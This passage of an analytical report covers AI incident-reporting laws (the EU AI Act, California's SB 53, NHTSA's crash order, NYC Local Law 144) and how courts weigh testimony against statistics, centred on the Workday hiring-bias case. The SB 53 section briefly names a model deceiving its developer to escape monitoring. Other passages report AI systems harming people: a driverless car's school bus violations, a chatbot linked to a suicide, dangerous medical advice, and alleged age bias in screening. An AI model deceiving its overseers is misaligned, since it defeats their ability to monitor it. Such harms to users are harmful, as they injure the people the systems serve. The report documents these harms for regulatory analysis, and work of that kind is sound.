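| US crash-reporting order | Vehicle makers and operators | A crash with automated driving in use shortly before | 5 days if serious, monthly if minor | Not required |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer | Use of an automated hiring tool | An audit within the year before use | Selection rates by sex and race |

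#### The EU AI Act

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident to the national authority in the country where it happened. The provider may send an incomplete report to meet the deadline, but must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the cause. That rule should help preserve the version a reviewer would need to replay the incident.

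Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. High-risk systems on the market before these dates stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On the plainest reading, a company that already sells hiring software to private employers has nothing to report under Article 73 today and may never have anything to report.

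Even when the reporting duty applies, it works poorly for harms that are visible only in group rates. A hiring tool's provider can't see a disparity in any single rejection, so it would have to calculate each group's rejection rate before it knew it had an incident to report. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance, which could supply those rates. But Article 73's deadlines run from when the provider or its customer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that analyses its data carelessly will have fewer incidents to report.

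Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. The complainant does not need to have been harmed or to provide statistics. However, the complaint must allege a breach, and much of what users report about chatbots breaks no rule in the Act. Until December 2027, most valid complaints will probably concern banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, or the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026.

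Some complaints go to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the complaint form asks for the country and a detailed description, and excludes breaches of other EU or national laws. Someone complaining about both data protection and discrimination by the same chatbot may therefore have to write to several bodies, each of which will see only part of the pattern.

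#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. It counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is tampering with a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), that results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if that materially increases catastrophic risk.

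The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include exposure, which is reasonable because regulators don't need a rate to decide whether to investigate a stolen model that has killed someone. But the threshold excludes nearly all the harms that users report. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, as in the Raines' lawsuit, probably wouldn't qualify. Members of the public can also submit reports, but they will rarely know enough about a model's weights or monitoring to recognise an incident.

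#### US crash reports

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021 and amended it in June 2025. It covers crashes in which automated driving, or an advanced driver-assistance system, was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

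Santoro treats driverless cars as an exception to the shortage of exposure data, but their mileage figures come from companies such as Waymo and from California's testing rules. The federal order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, as NHTSA warns users of the data. The agency also warns that some companies' cars report crashes automatically while other companies rely on customer reports, so a company with better monitoring can look more dangerous. Because the order covers only crashes, it did not require Waymo to report the school bus violations that led to its recall.

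#### A duty that starts with a rate

New York City requires employers to measure outcomes whether or not anyone complains. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group:

> impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

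If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

The city also has to find employers that ignore the law. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective, partly because officials had misrouted complaints and reviewed employers' published audits superficially. Applicants' complaints matter even under a law based on rates, because an employer that never commissioned an audit has no rates to publish.

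### How US courts combine testimony and statistics

#### Teamsters: numbers with witnesses

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs, which paid better than its other driving work. People who were Black or had Spanish surnames held 571 of the company's 6,472 jobs but only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance driving jobs. They would have held about 160 of those driving jobs in proportion to their share of the workforce.

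The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. Witnesses said the company had ignored their requests for driving jobs or misled them about the requirements. The Supreme Court wrote that the witnesses had "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life". The company could have argued that few minority workers wanted the jobs, and the testimony was evidence against that because the witnesses had asked for them.

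The case is a weak precedent for subtler disparities. The Court was considering a figure close to zero, and it warned that the usefulness of statistics depends on the surrounding facts. The government also had to prove that intentional discrimination was the company's regular practice, which a gap of two percentage points would rarely establish. After it had proved this, the courts still had to decide person by person who was owed a remedy.

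#### Dukes: too few accounts for too many people

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked for the retailer wanted to sue over pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. They offered regional statistics, an expert on the company's culture and about 120 individual accounts. The Supreme Court found, 5–4, that they had not shown a question common to the whole class, because Wal-Mart left these decisions largely to local managers and a regional pay gap might come from a few stores.

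The majority compared the accounts with those in *Teamsters*, where there was about one for every eight class members. The Wal-Mart plaintiffs had one for every 12,500 class members. Their accounts came from 235 of the company's 3,400 stores, and there were none from 14 states.

That comparison is statistically misleading. A random sample of 120 women would have described a group of 1.5 million about as precisely as a group of 1,500, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. These accounts couldn't show how common such treatment was elsewhere because the women weren't chosen at random. An operator that receives 120 complaints from 10 million users should likewise ask how the complaints reached it before dismissing them as a tiny fraction.

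*Dukes* decided only whether the women could sue together. The Court did not rule that Wal-Mart had treated women fairly, or that a person suing alone needs a minimum number of similar accounts. It said that applicants who had all taken the same biased test could form a class. That exception matters for AI because one piece of software can make or shape decisions for thousands of employers.

#### Matrixx: no test of statistical significance

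*Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned reports that Zicam, a nasal cold remedy, had destroyed people's sense of smell. Investors accused Zicam's maker, Matrixx, of misleading them by forecasting strong growth and calling the link between Zicam and loss of smell "completely unfounded" despite knowing of reports from doctors and researchers. Matrixx argued that reports too few to be statistically significant could not matter to a reasonable investor.

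The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. It reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so investors may reasonably care about it too. In this case, the reports came from medical professionals, described a plausible mechanism and concerned the company's most important product.

The decision doesn't oblige operators to publish every complaint. The Court said that the mere existence of adverse event reports isn't enough to require disclosure, and that a company can often stay silent if its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading. It also let the case proceed without deciding whether Zicam caused the injuries. For an AI company, the closest parallel would be telling investors that its chatbot is safe while holding well-documented reports that it isn't.

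### One applicant's rejections and 15,000 claims

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time. Some rejections arrived within hours, which Mobley took as a sign that no person had read his application, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. He sued Workday in February 2023.

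Mobley's experience can't show whether the software was biased. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. An applicant with that average chance at each job would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of 100 rejections in a row. For someone with a 3% chance at each job, perhaps because the jobs were unusually competitive, it would be about 1 in 20. Among millions of applicants, many will have a record like Mobley's whether or not the software is biased.

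On 16 May 2025 the judge nonetheless allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). She relied on the accounts of Mobley and four others, and on the allegation that one AI system had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them all. She cited the passage in *Dukes* about biased tests. She reasoned that the question of whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage has one answer for the whole group, so differences in their qualifications didn't prevent them from suing together.

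The standard at this stage was deliberately low because the only consequence was a notice to possible members. To win, the applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Workday says 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the period, and more than 15,000 of the people who applied have chosen to join the case. Because they selected themselves, their number is some indication of how many people suspect the system but can't be used to estimate how often it disadvantaged applicants.

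On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a much larger class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed it on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. The judge is due to hear Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the three disputed features came from two companies and work differently for each customer. If the judge accepts that, the case will look more like Wal-Mart, where managers made decisions independently, than like a case about a single test applied to everyone.

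Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 the judge had suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age, at least for finding people to notify. Without some such substitute, the age claim has thousands of individual accounts but no statistics to support it.

Its most interesting argument is that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison would be useful if it used rates. Suppose employers without the feature interview 5% of younger applicants and 4% of older ones, while employers with it interview 5% and 2%. Older applicants would get no interview 96% of the time from the first group and 98% from the second, so their accounts of the two would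 be nearly identical even though the feature had halved their chance of an interview. Counting rejections therefore can't establish whether the software harmed older applicants.

Private lawsuits like this one matter more since an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed. A higher court could end the age claim on that ground before anyone establishes how the software treats older people.

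### Whether mandatory reporting improves the evidence

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) argue that companies should have to report certain incidents, because voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They would keep voluntary and public channels for everything else, and use the same definitions for mandatory, voluntary and public reports. They also want an independent board to investigate the most serious cases, as happens in transport.

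Santoro objects that better counts of harmful cases still don't show how often harm occurs. Suppose a law requires two chatbot companies to report every confirmed case of dangerous medical advice, and both fully comply. The first handles 60 million medical conversations and reports 30 cases, while the second handles 5 million and reports 10. The second company's rate is four times as high, at 2 cases per million conversations versus 0.5, but the counts alone would make the first look three times as dangerous.

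Each argument is right about a different use of the evidence. A regulator may need only one good report to discover a new fault, and NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Waymo and school buses after the media reported a single incident. A duty to report makes such discoveries less dependent on journalists, whose coverage proved a poor guide to driverless-car collisions in California. The regulator also needs data on exposure to compare companies or judge whether a system is getting safer.

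Mandatory reporting may not make the counts complete. The undercount of at least 12,000 medical device events happened under a mandatory scheme. A company can report only the harms it knows about, and if it expects bad publicity from every report, it has a reason not to look for them. Dixon and Frase suggest collecting some of the data automatically, which would leave less to the company's discretion. However, software can't record a harm that happens after the user closes the app.

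Requiring exposure figures under these laws would add fairly little work for many systems. With each incident report, a chatbot company could state how many users and conversations the same version had in the previous month, figures it probably already has. The regulator would have to set the units. Hospitals would find it harder to supply such figures because many of their records don't show when AI contributed to a decision.

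Santoro also wants exposure in healthcare broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, so that regulators can stratify the rates. This is the most demanding part of the proposal because it would require organisations to hold sensitive information that many don't collect or would rather not. A vendor whose records contain no ages can't calculate a rate for people over 40, however many incidents it must report.
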